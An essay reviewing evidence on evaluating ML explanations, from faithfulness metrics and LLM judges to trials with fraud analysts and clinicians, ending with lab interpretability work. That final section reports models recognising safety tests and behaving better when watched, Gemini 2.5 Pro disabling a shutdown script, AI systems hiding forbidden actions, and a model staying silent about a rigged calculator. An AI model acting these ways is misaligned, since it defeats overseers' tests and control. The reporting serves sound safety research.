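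Over all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with this quality score (r = 0.31), and it accounted for about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were all weaker than 0.1. Within the datasets, the results differed:

| Dataset | Counterfactuals | Correlations with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | Several metrics between −0.38 and −0.64 |
| Obesity | 30 | Several metrics between 0.37 and 0.52 |
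| Heart disease | 25 | None significant |

Diversity, for instance, correlated negatively with the ratings in the mushroom dataset and positively in the obesity dataset. Opposite correlations like these can cancel out when the datasets are combined.

Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and richer explanations for obesity. This inference holds only if higher ratings are better, but on their scale 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no". They don't mention reversing the scale, and if they didn't, the preferences were the opposite. The correlations are equally strong either way.

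Combining the metrics didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations with several kinds of prediction model, and most predicted the ratings worse than guessing the average would. In their most detailed example, satisfaction with the heart-disease counterfactuals, the best combination explained a third of the variation, but it was picked from 127 combinations tested on only 25 counterfactuals.

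Within each dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Individual raters also agreed little with one another, which limits how well any metric could predict their ratings. Because all the counterfactuals came from one method, the study doesn't show whether the metrics could distinguish a good method from a bad one.

Colin and colleagues measured what people could do after seeing explanations, while Liedeker and colleagues measured what people thought of the explanations. The food experiment showed that people can prefer the explanation that is worse at helping them catch mistakes, so a metric could predict one of these measures and not the other.

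Training a metric to predict people's opinions doesn't solve the problem. Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a network to predict their annotators' ratings of image explanations. Its predictions correlated with the most common rating at about 0.50 on whether the explanation matched the annotator's own, and at only 0.25 on whether it was easy to understand. A single annotator's ratings correlated at 0.84 and 0.72, although these figures are somewhat inflated because each annotator's rating helped determine the most common one. When the researchers generated heatmaps solely to maximise the predicted rating, the heatmaps began to highlight spurious regions, because they no longer had to reflect the behaviour of the model being explained.

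### What a weak correlation can show

Petsiuk and colleagues designed the deletion test to measure whether a heatmap matches the model, and they left people out on purpose. I think this is a good defence of the test against the criticism that it doesn't predict usefulness, but it doesn't defend papers that use a better deletion score as evidence that a new method will help users.

The weak correlation may also reflect a poor metric rather than a poor criterion. Deletion scores depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. Liedeker and colleagues cite a benchmark, M4, in which common faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with one another and sometimes ranked methods in contradictory orders, so they can't all be good measures of faithfulness.

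An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the true correlation between faithfulness and usefulness is 0.8, but the deletion score has a correlation of only 0.4 with true faithfulness, and the utility score has a correlation of 0.8 with true usefulness. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, the scores will have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.26. Six heatmaps are too few to distinguish that from zero.

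The experiment with imaginary aliens avoided this problem because the researchers optimised the feature scores for faithfulness instead of relying on a metric to compare existing methods. Faithful scores did best on one of the tasks, so faithfulness can be useful even if the deletion score is a bad guide to usefulness. However, developers still have no reliable score for choosing a method.

The utility score is also limited because it comes from a prediction task. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) lists forward simulation, which means predicting a model's output, among the proxy tasks. In the apartment experiments, people who were better at predicting the model were no better at deciding when to follow it.

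How much this matters depends on the task. Someone who learns to predict the husky classifier has probably noticed that it relies on the background, which is what a developer needs to know. It is less clear how a botanist could use the ability to predict the leaf classifier. Colin and colleagues tested only lay people, and they acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice may not be best for an expert.

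### Simulated users trained for one task

Colin and colleagues estimated that testing one method on one task cost about $50, because lay people could finish in five to eight minutes. Studies with professionals cost much more, so researchers have looked for ways to test fewer explanations.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, replaced the human participants with a machine-learning model trained for the task in question. The procedure has three steps:

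1. Choose a question that users need to answer, and generate many examples with known answers. Each example contains what a user would see, such as the case, the model's prediction and the explanation.
2. Train a separate simulated user for each type of explanation to answer the question from this information.
3. Test each simulated user on new examples. Higher accuracy means that the explanation contains more usable information about the question.

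For comparison with real people, Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with 80 online workers each, 20 for every type of explanation. The workers practised on 15 examples with feedback and then answered 15 more without it. In one experiment, they had to say whether increasing a feature would raise a model's output. In the other, they had to detect whether a model's training data contained the false ages from the study by Kaur and colleagues:

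| Question | Who answered | LIME | SHAP | GAM | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the output rise? | Simulated users | 99.7% | 64.9% | 63.5% | 60.3% |
| | People | 69.4% | 41.4% | 45.7% | 48.6% |
| Are the ages false? | Simulated users | 75.9% | 100% | 100% | 67.3% |
| | People | 48.0% | 67.4% | 64.4% | 40.7% |

For both simulated users and people, LIME was the best explanation for the first question, while SHAP and the GAM were the best for the second. SHAP did poorly on the first question, as the proofs about feature scores would suggest. The two experiments are some of the clearest evidence that the ranking of explanation methods can reverse between tasks, so a single score for each method couldn't have predicted both results.

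Chen and colleagues also used the simulated users to design the second experiment. With SHAP scores for a single person, the simulated users detected the false ages only 63% of the time, but with scores for 100 people they were almost always right. The researchers therefore showed participants plots of the scores for 1,000 people.

A third comparison used results from an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal, in which people predicted a model's output. People were right 82% of the time with LIME, 76% with Anchors (which gives if-then rules) and 71% without explanations. The simulated users produced the same ranking.

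The simulated users did much better than people because they test whether the explanation contains the answer, not whether a person can find it there. A simulated user might do equally well with the highlighted maze route and the written directions, which contained the same information but differed greatly in how they helped people. The method can also reject explanations that help people. The random heatmaps that helped people spot deceptive hotel reviews contained no information, so a simulated user would have rejected them. Chen and colleagues advise choosing explanations that are also faithful, stable and suitable for people, and say that simulations should inform user studies, not replace them. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) place simulations between abstract metrics and experiments with people, as a way to narrow down the candidates.

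*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to real data from an earlier trial with professional fraud analysts. The simulated users learned from 1,000 transactions and judged another 500, and the researchers measured the revenue lost through the users' wrong decisions. None of the three types of explanation led to detectably better decisions than the fraud model's score alone. The result was the same for the analysts.

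This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two imprecise studies can easily both fail to find a difference. The simulated users were no better than the fraud model's score at predicting which transactions an analyst would call fraudulent. They didn't reproduce how analysts think, but they might help a company decide which explanations to test.

### Language models as judges

A simulated user has to be trained for each task, whereas a general-purpose language model can rate an explanation without that training. In interviews described in *ExCritique* (2026), industry participants said they almost always used automated judges to evaluate generated text because they had to work quickly and could rarely get people to do it. They also found the judges' scores hard to interpret and verify.

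*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from SHAP, LIME, two methods that describe a whole model, and DiCE, which generates counterfactuals. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to answer as a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user without technical knowledge. It rated eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness, from 1 to 7. The study collected more than 17,000 sets of ratings.

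To check the language model's ratings, the researchers asked 48 people to rate six explanations of a prediction about one telephone customer. For the four text-only explanations, they compared the average human and language-model ratings on each of the eight qualities. The resulting 32 pairs of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69.

That figure is weak evidence that the language model can pick the better explanation. If people and the model both rated every explanation high for clarity and low for transparency, the 32 pairs would be strongly correlated even if the two disagreed completely about which explanation was clearest. Agreement within each quality matters more for choosing an explanation, and it ranged from 1.0 for simplicity and transparency to 0.2 for trust calibration and −0.89 for actionability. Each of these figures is based on only four explanations, so even the highest and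 lowest are unreliable. Two random rankings of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly.

To rate faithfulness, GPT-5.4 was given the explanation, a description of the task and the model's prediction, but it couldn't run the model to check whether the explanation was true. Its ratings had almost no relationship with a deletion-type metric (−0.13), although they correlated strongly with stability (up to 0.75). Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues point out that the correlation with stability may simply reflect SHAP's higher scores on both. The prompt also named the explanation method, so GPT-5.4 may have relied partly on SHAP's reputation, as some data scientists did when explanations disagreed.

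The ratings for the four roles are also largely untested. The language model gave most explanations lower ratings when it answered as an end user, which is plausible. But the researchers averaged its ratings across the roles before comparing them with people's ratings, so the comparison doesn't show whether real managers or end users would agree. The researchers present the system as a way to screen explanations before studies with people.

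### Language models as participants

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave language models the participants' job instead of the judge's. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, took part in adapted versions of five earlier experiments. The researchers compared the order in which explanations had helped people with the order in which they helped the language models:

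| Task | Types of explanation ranked | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a model that predicts diabetes | 3 | 0.57 |
| Learning a rule from examples | 3 | 0.71 |
| Predicting income with an AI's advice | 3 | 0.67 |
| Deciding whether to see a recommended film | 6 | 0.76 |
| Deciding whether to follow advice on getting a loan | See below | 0.51 |

The counts include conditions without an explanation. The original materials for the loan task were unavailable, so Kenny and colleagues instead tested whether language models were less willing to make larger changes, as people had been.

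The average over all five tasks was 0.65. Agreement was positive in most cases, but rankings of three conditions are easy to match by chance. Half of all possible orders correlate positively with the human ranking, and one in six matches it exactly. The human rankings were also uncertain. In the rule-learning experiment, people's average accuracy in the three conditions was 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, but the calculation treats this order as certain.

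No language model was dependable on every task. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order exactly for learning a rule and predicting income, but its order had a correlation of −0.5 with the human one for improving the diabetes model. Kenny and colleagues examined 420 of the models' attempts at this last task and found that 21% contradicted details in the prompt, such as feature values or rules. But these errors didn't clearly separate successful attempts from unsuccessful ones, so they may not explain the failures.

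Language models can also be too good at a task to stand in for people. They identified people's professions from short biographies so well without help that explanations could do little to improve their performance. Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main results, which makes the average look better than it would with every test included.

They also found that language models were more likely to reproduce a difference between explanations when that difference had been large among people (a correlation of 0.54 over 26 comparisons). But large differences are also the easiest to detect in a small study with people, so replacing human participants would save the most money on close comparisons, where language models are least dependable.

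## Trials with professionals doing their own work

Fraud analysts, unlike online workers and language models, do the kind of job that most explanations are supposed to help with. Three analysts took part in two experiments whose results seem to contradict each other.

The analysts review payments for an online retailer. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, first scores every payment for fraud risk. The system approves payments with low scores and rejects those with very high scores. The analysts mostly see the payments in between, where the model's predictions are least certain.

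In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had the analysts judge 1,300 past payments, half of them fraudulent. For the first 200, the analysts saw only the payment details. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score, and for the rest, they saw the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed six features with their scores from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a feature-attribution method for tree-based models).

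| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. However, none of the gains over the score alone was statistically significant, and the analysts were still most accurate without any help from the model.

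These are poor results for professionals, since tossing a coin would have given 50%. The sample may partly explain them. Half of its payments were fraudulent, compared with only about 15% of those analysts normally review, and people who expect so little fraud will approve too many payments. The analysts never caught more than 36% of the frauds.

### Counting money instead of mistakes

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) redesigned the experiment to make it more like the analysts' real work. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, they object to accuracy as a measure because it treats a missed fraud and a wrongly blocked sale as equally bad, whatever the payment is worth. They used percent dollar regret instead, which is the share of the possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

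regret = (0.8 × value of wrongly blocked sales + 3 × value of missed frauds) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

The researchers estimated these numbers from the retailer's data and from conversations with the analysts:

- A legitimate sale is worth 4 times its price, because the customer's future purchases are worth about three times as much as the present one.
- A wrongly blocked sale costs 0.8 times its price. There is a 50% chance of losing the sale, which costs 0.5 on average, and a 10% chance of losing the customer's future purchases, which costs 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.
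- A missed fraud costs 3 times its price. The retailer loses the goods and pays a surcharge, and it may also attract more fraud or penalties from card processors.

The appendix gives the last number as −3, but the formula adds it to the losses, so it has to be +3. With −3, missing a fraud would reduce the regret.

Suppose three analysts each review 100 payments of equal value, 15 of them fraudulent. The 85 legitimate payments are worth 85 × 4 = 340.

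| Analyst | Sales wrongly blocked | Frauds missed | Accuracy | Loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 85% | 10 × 0.8 + 5 × 3 = 23 | 6.8% |
| B | 4 | 8 | 88% | 4 × 0.8 + 8 × 3 = 27.2 | 8.0% |
| C (approves everything) | 0 | 15 | 85% | 15 × 3 = 45 | 13.2% |

B makes fewer mistakes than A but loses more money. C is as accurate as A without checking any payments, but loses almost twice as much.

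At these costs, an analyst who has to approve or block a payment should block it once the chance of fraud is above about 21%. An analyst who only wants to be right as often as possible would wait until it reached 50%.

### The second fraud experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the natural fraud rate of 15% and used 500 payments for each condition. They also let analysts escalate suspicious payments to a senior colleague, as analysts can at work. The researchers assumed that the senior colleague would always decide correctly and added ten minutes to the decision time.

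The trial included two new controls. One showed explanations made of randomly chosen features. The other showed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the last two digits of the card number or the seconds in the time of purchase. If real explanations help because of their content, they should outperform both controls.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per decision |
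|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

LIME had the highest accuracy and the worst regret. Analysts using LIME approved more payments than they did with the score alone, so they blocked fewer honest customers but missed more fraud. Someone choosing a method by accuracy would have picked the one that lost the most money. Accuracy was a very poor guide here, because approving every payment would have been more accurate than any row in the table.

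The differences in regret were not statistically significant, even with other plausible costs. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the experiment doesn't show that LIME is harmful, nor can it rule out a modest benefit or harm from any of the explanations.

The effect on speed is clearer. The score alone saved 28 seconds per decision, about 22 of which came from fewer escalations (2.2% of payments, down from 5.9%). Explanations reduced this saving, and analysts were significantly slower with SHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone.

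Explanations also made the analysts more confident. They were sure of their decisions 36% of the time with LIME, 24% with the score alone and 12% with only the payment details. But they didn't escalate fewer payments with explanations, although one would expect them to if they really had less doubt.

Analysts could tell that the random and irrelevant explanations used as controls were bad, and rated the available information as worse than when they had only the payment details. But their decisions were about as good as with real explanations. The controls came last, so the analysts may have learned to ignore the explanations by then.

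### How much the two experiments disagree

The second paper describes the accuracy gain from explanations in the first experiment as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues had reported no significant difference between any explanation and the score alone. The two experiments therefore agree on that comparison, and their results differ less than the second paper suggests.

The score itself lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points in the first experiment but raised it by almost 6 in the second. The change in the fraud rate is a plausible reason for the difference, but the researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell.

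The analysts' opinions weren't consistent either. In the first experiment, they liked LIME least, possibly because its explanations often repeated the same features, one of which appeared in 90% of them. In the second, they were most confident with LIME and rated the information it provided highest. The analysts were asked different questions in the two experiments, but a company that chose a method by asking its analysts could have reached opposite conclusions a year apart.

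Both experiments had only three participants, who went through the conditions in sequence, so an improvement from one stage to the next could come from practice. Each stage was also short, and the analysts got no feedback, whereas at work they regularly hear which cases they got wrong. In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they stopped using explanations that made no sense. Another checked every explanation against the data, which they might not take the time to do with live payments.

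These limits matter less for the company, because the three analysts were the only ones available for this work and so were the people who would have used the explanations. The experiment can't show how other analysts would respond.

### Factory workers and radiologists with heatmaps

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which explanations clearly helped. In the first, workers at a Siemens factory looked at 200 pictures of circuit boards and rejected those with defects. In the second, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either an AI's score for every image or the same score with a heatmap of the suspicious area.

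| | Factory workers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a defect or lesion | 28 of 200 | 7 of 50 |
| Defects or lesions the AI detected | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| Gain from adding the heatmap (percentage points) | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| 95% interval | 3.3 to 12.0 | 1.1 to 8.3 |

Both groups saw the same scores, so the gain must come from the heatmaps. These experiments were also much larger than those with the fraud analysts. The number of assessments implies 48 workers and 113 radiologists.

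A worker can look at the highlighted part of a circuit board and see whether a component is missing, much as people could check a highlighted route through a maze. A fraud analyst who is told that an unusual shipping address raised the fraud score can confirm the address, but still doesn't know whether the order is fraudulent.

The heatmap for the circuit boards also suited the job, because it marked places where a product differed from a faultless one, which is what inspectors look for. The factory result is therefore good evidence for this type of heatmap in this type of inspection. The X-ray result is less secure. It depends on only seven images with lesions, so one very good or very bad heatmap could have changed it noticeably.

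### Clinicians who responded in different ways

An average can hide that explanations help some professionals and hinder others. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The clinicians first worked alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images from the model's training data, for example to show a resemblance to a 30-week fetus.

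The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second improvement was not significant (p = 0.6). But the researchers analysed the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which makes an improvement harder to detect. With only ten clinicians, they could also have missed a useful effect.

The model's own error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it. Explanations didn't make them rely on it significantly more. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

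Some clinicians' estimates got worse with explanations. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as their age, experience or attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit. But those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to improve (finding them helpful had a correlation of 0.74 with a fall in error). This differs from the experiments with lay people, where preferences were a poor guide to performance. People may find it easier to judge whether an explanation is helping when they know the subject, though with ten participants this is only a guess. The task also differed from the clinicians' normal work, in which they take measurements from the scan rather than estimate age by eye.

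Dermatologists varied as well. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 skin lesions, half of which were melanomas. They judged each image first with an AI's diagnosis, and later with an explanation as well. The explanation named a feature that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and marked where it was.

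Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), or roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the images without explanations first, so a second look could account for some of the improvement. Chanda and colleagues point to evidence that doctors rarely remember medical images, but a group that judged the images twice without explanations would have shown how much the second look helped.

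An earlier version of the system showed dermatologists every explanation it found, including doubtful ones, and did not significantly improve their diagnoses. This time, the researchers showed only the explanation the system was most confident about. They suspect this helped, although they also improved the classifier and simplified the task.

### Seeing that a model is wrong

Jabbour and colleagues studied whether explanations protect people from a bad model, which is the hardest test for an explanation. They surveyed hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. As The Hospitalist reports, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

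*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that predictions from deliberately biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with no AI, and that explanations did not reduce this loss. With a normal model and explanations, accuracy was 4.4 points higher than with no AI. This gain combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation.

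The explanations openly showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. An attentive clinician could have concluded that the prediction was worthless, but would still have had to make the diagnosis. In contrast, a factory worker who sees an intact component under the highlight knows that the suspected defect isn't there.

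This is a serious problem for anyone who expects explanations to work as a safety measure. These explanations would have been very useful to a developer looking for bias, but they didn't help the clinicians diagnose a patient.

### A language model's reasoning as an explanation

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases to diagnose. A control group worked alone. The other three groups received advice from GPT-4 in different formats:

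| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group (percentage points) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first one listed | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw a plain diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps doctors notice and correct the model's errors.

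The last column doesn't support that, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the plain diagnosis. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate, so the group shown the reasoning received better advice. That could account for much of the gain, since radiologists in both groups usually followed correct diagnoses.

The researchers tried to correct for this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, the results still favoured the reasoning. When they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, reasoning had no significant effect, but this left fewer cases to compare. The experiment shows that asking for step-by-step reasoning can be a good idea, but it doesn't establish that the benefit comes from reading the reasoning.

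Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses followed its first suggestion most of the time, even when it was wrong. The format seems to fit the way doctors work, since they routinely consider several possible diagnoses, but designers can't rely on that fit to prevent users from following wrong suggestions.

### Matching papers to reviewers

Sometimes the person making a decision doesn't need to know anything about the model. Academic conferences use software to score how well each potential reviewer's publications match a submitted paper, and an organiser then chooses from the best matches. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what would help organisers make that choice.

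The test used 271 online workers rather than organisers. They read a short summary and had up to three minutes to decide which of three news articles it described. A language model gave each article a similarity score. On the hard questions, all three articles covered the same topic, and the highest-scoring article was correct a third of the time, which is no better than chance.

With the scores alone, people got 46.6% of the hard questions right. When SHAP highlighted the words that had raised or lowered the scores, they got 35.2%, and with an automatic summary of each article they got 36.7%. They did best, at 58.6%, with highlights on the sentences in each article that were closest in meaning to those in the summary. These highlights also made them faster, taking 33 seconds per hard question instead of 42.

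SHAP explained where the scores came from, but the scores barely distinguished the articles, so even a perfect explanation would not have helped the participants. In one example, the detail that identified the right article was that a volcanic eruption had raised river levels. The sentence matching highlighted this detail, but SHAP didn't visibly highlight it. Most people in every group nevertheless said that their highlights were helpful.

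The successful highlights help people compare two texts rather than explain the model. The task was well suited to them because Kim and colleagues had edited some summaries to include a detail found in only one article. A conference organiser has no such detail to look for when choosing reviewers. The best reviewer may be someone who has worked on a related method, and several people may be equally suitable.

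Chen and Talwalkar later wrote about this study and the second fraud experiment, and concluded that existing explanation methods "are not useful for decision-making". That conclusion is too broad, because the fraud experiment tested only three feature-attribution methods in one company, the matching experiment tested SHAP on lay people, and the Siemens workers made better decisions with a heatmap. Chen and Talwalkar also recommended designing the help around the decision, which fits all three results.

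### Why there are so few of these trials

Researchers need professionals with time to take part, and there may not be many. Chen and Talwalkar recall that the fraud analysts had to fit the experiment around their daily work. Researchers also need cases with known answers. A retailer eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, and a biopsy can confirm a melanoma, but nobody finds out whether a rejected job applicant would have done well.

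Small effects make this much harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting the average benefit in Haag's meta-analysis (0.09 standard deviations), an experiment with two separate groups would need nearly 2,000 people in each. Having the same people work both with and without explanations reduces the number needed, but practice can distort the results, as it may have done with the fraud analysts and the dermatologists.

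Many trials with professionals also lack a condition in which participants see a model's predictions without explanations. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians predicted how lung-cancer patients would fare, first unaided and then with a model's predictions and SHAP scores. Their accuracy in predicting whether the disease would be controlled rose from 57% to 65%. Because they never saw the predictions without the SHAP scores, it is unclear whether the scores contributed to the improvement.

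This makes literature surveys hard to interpret. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) counted 34 studies that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' decisions, 23 of which reported a positive effect. This count doesn't measure the size of the effects, and researchers can attribute an effect to the explanation only if they also tested the prediction without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) still recommends that future studies make this comparison.

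### Using a result in another workplace

Heatmaps like those in the Siemens experiment would probably help another company's inspectors if they also look for visible defects under time pressure, with a model of similar quality. The benefit is much less certain if the defects are hard to see even when someone points to them, or if the inspectors are already as good as they can be.

In decisions like the fraud analysts', the cost of mistakes can matter as much as the explanation. Suppose another retailer has the same payments but less loyal customers, half of whom never return after the system blocks them. A wrongly blocked sale now costs 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 times its price instead of 0.8. Analyst A, who blocked 10 honest customers and missed 5 frauds, has a regret of 10.3%, compared with 9.4% for Analyst B, who blocked 4 and missed 8.

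B is now the better analyst, although neither has changed any decisions. An explanation that made analysts more willing to approve payments, as LIME may have done, could lose money for the first retailer and make money for the second. Its effect could even vary within one company. The analysts said that their managers' priorities change with the client and the time of year. On Black Friday, for example, a slow decision may cost more than in an ordinary week.

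## Reports from developers using interpretability tools on language models

The companies that build large language models also have to explain them. Their engineers may need to find out why a model answered in the wrong language, or whether it behaves well only when it recognises a test. They usually call this work interpretability, and much of it involves activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). They have four main kinds of tool:

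- A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, for example from honest and dishonest answers. It answers one question that the engineers chose beforehand.
- A sparse autoencoder splits each activation into a few features from a large learned set. Someone then has to work out what a feature stands for, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.
- Text translators describe an activation in ordinary language. Some, called activation oracles, answer a specific question about it.
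- The model can write an explanation itself, either as reasoning before it answers or as a comment afterwards. Reading this requires no access to the activations.

### From complete accounts to particular jobs

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, long hoped to fully describe the mechanisms of a neural network. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team now concentrates on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people may miss more if they read only what a model writes. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Anthropic already uses text translations of activations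 to help monitor its deployed models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which its leader, Neel Nanda, described in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had judged them largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few features, but nobody could tell from a better score what the tool was useful for.

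Practical tasks were more informative. The team had expected probes built on a few sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that mark whether a model knows facts about a person. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders but did not conclude that they were useless.

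One of Nanda's examples is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model was recognising the tests. Anthropic's researchers identified a direction in its activations associated with being tested and subtracted it, a technique called steering, which raised the rate to about 8%. They didn't need a complete account of the model to find out that the original result was misleading. Sparse autoencoders did no better here than simple steering.

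Sometimes a model's written reasoning is enough to find an explanation for its behaviour. DeepMind researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This result supports the explanation much better than the reasoning alone, which could have been plausible but wrong.

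### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic trains one of its text translators. It consists of two modified copies of the model:

1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
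3. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and improves the second copy at reconstructing them.

The researchers score the result as

1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error when always guessing the mean activation)

so 0 is no better than guessing the mean and 1 is perfect. The translators they tested reached 0.6 to 0.8. This is a context-free criterion, since nobody has to say what the descriptions are for. Within each training run, descriptions became more informative as the score rose. Between models, the score was a less obvious guide. The translator for Claude Opus 4.6 had lower scores than those for two smaller models, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained known information. The models differ in other ways, which makes this comparison hard to interpret.

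The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were right more often than claims that appeared once. The researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, not for claims about the model's reasoning, so they use the descriptions mainly to form hypotheses, which they then test in other ways.

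Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the interpretability tool's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the only plausible clue, appeared in the message. This made the researchers suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. False details in the descriptions did little harm here because the researchers could check the training data.

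The tool helped with a real problem in this case, but the case doesn't show how well the engineers would have done without it. They might have found the same faulty examples by searching for answers in a different language from the prompt. Most reports of this kind come from the tool's builders, who chose which cases to describe, and the reports seldom include a comparison group.

The descriptions needed more cautious interpretation in a second case. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and they referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces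 how features influence an output, confirmed the early calculation but didn't establish what the references to deception meant, which matters most for judging the model's honesty.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

The translators can also reveal that a model has recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether a model takes destructive actions while coding. In 16% of runs, the descriptions showed signs that the model recognised the test, although it never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

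Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure of recognition changed in the expected direction. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, signs of recognition became less frequent or stayed the same in every test. Steering the model towards or away from recognising tests also changed the measure as expected.

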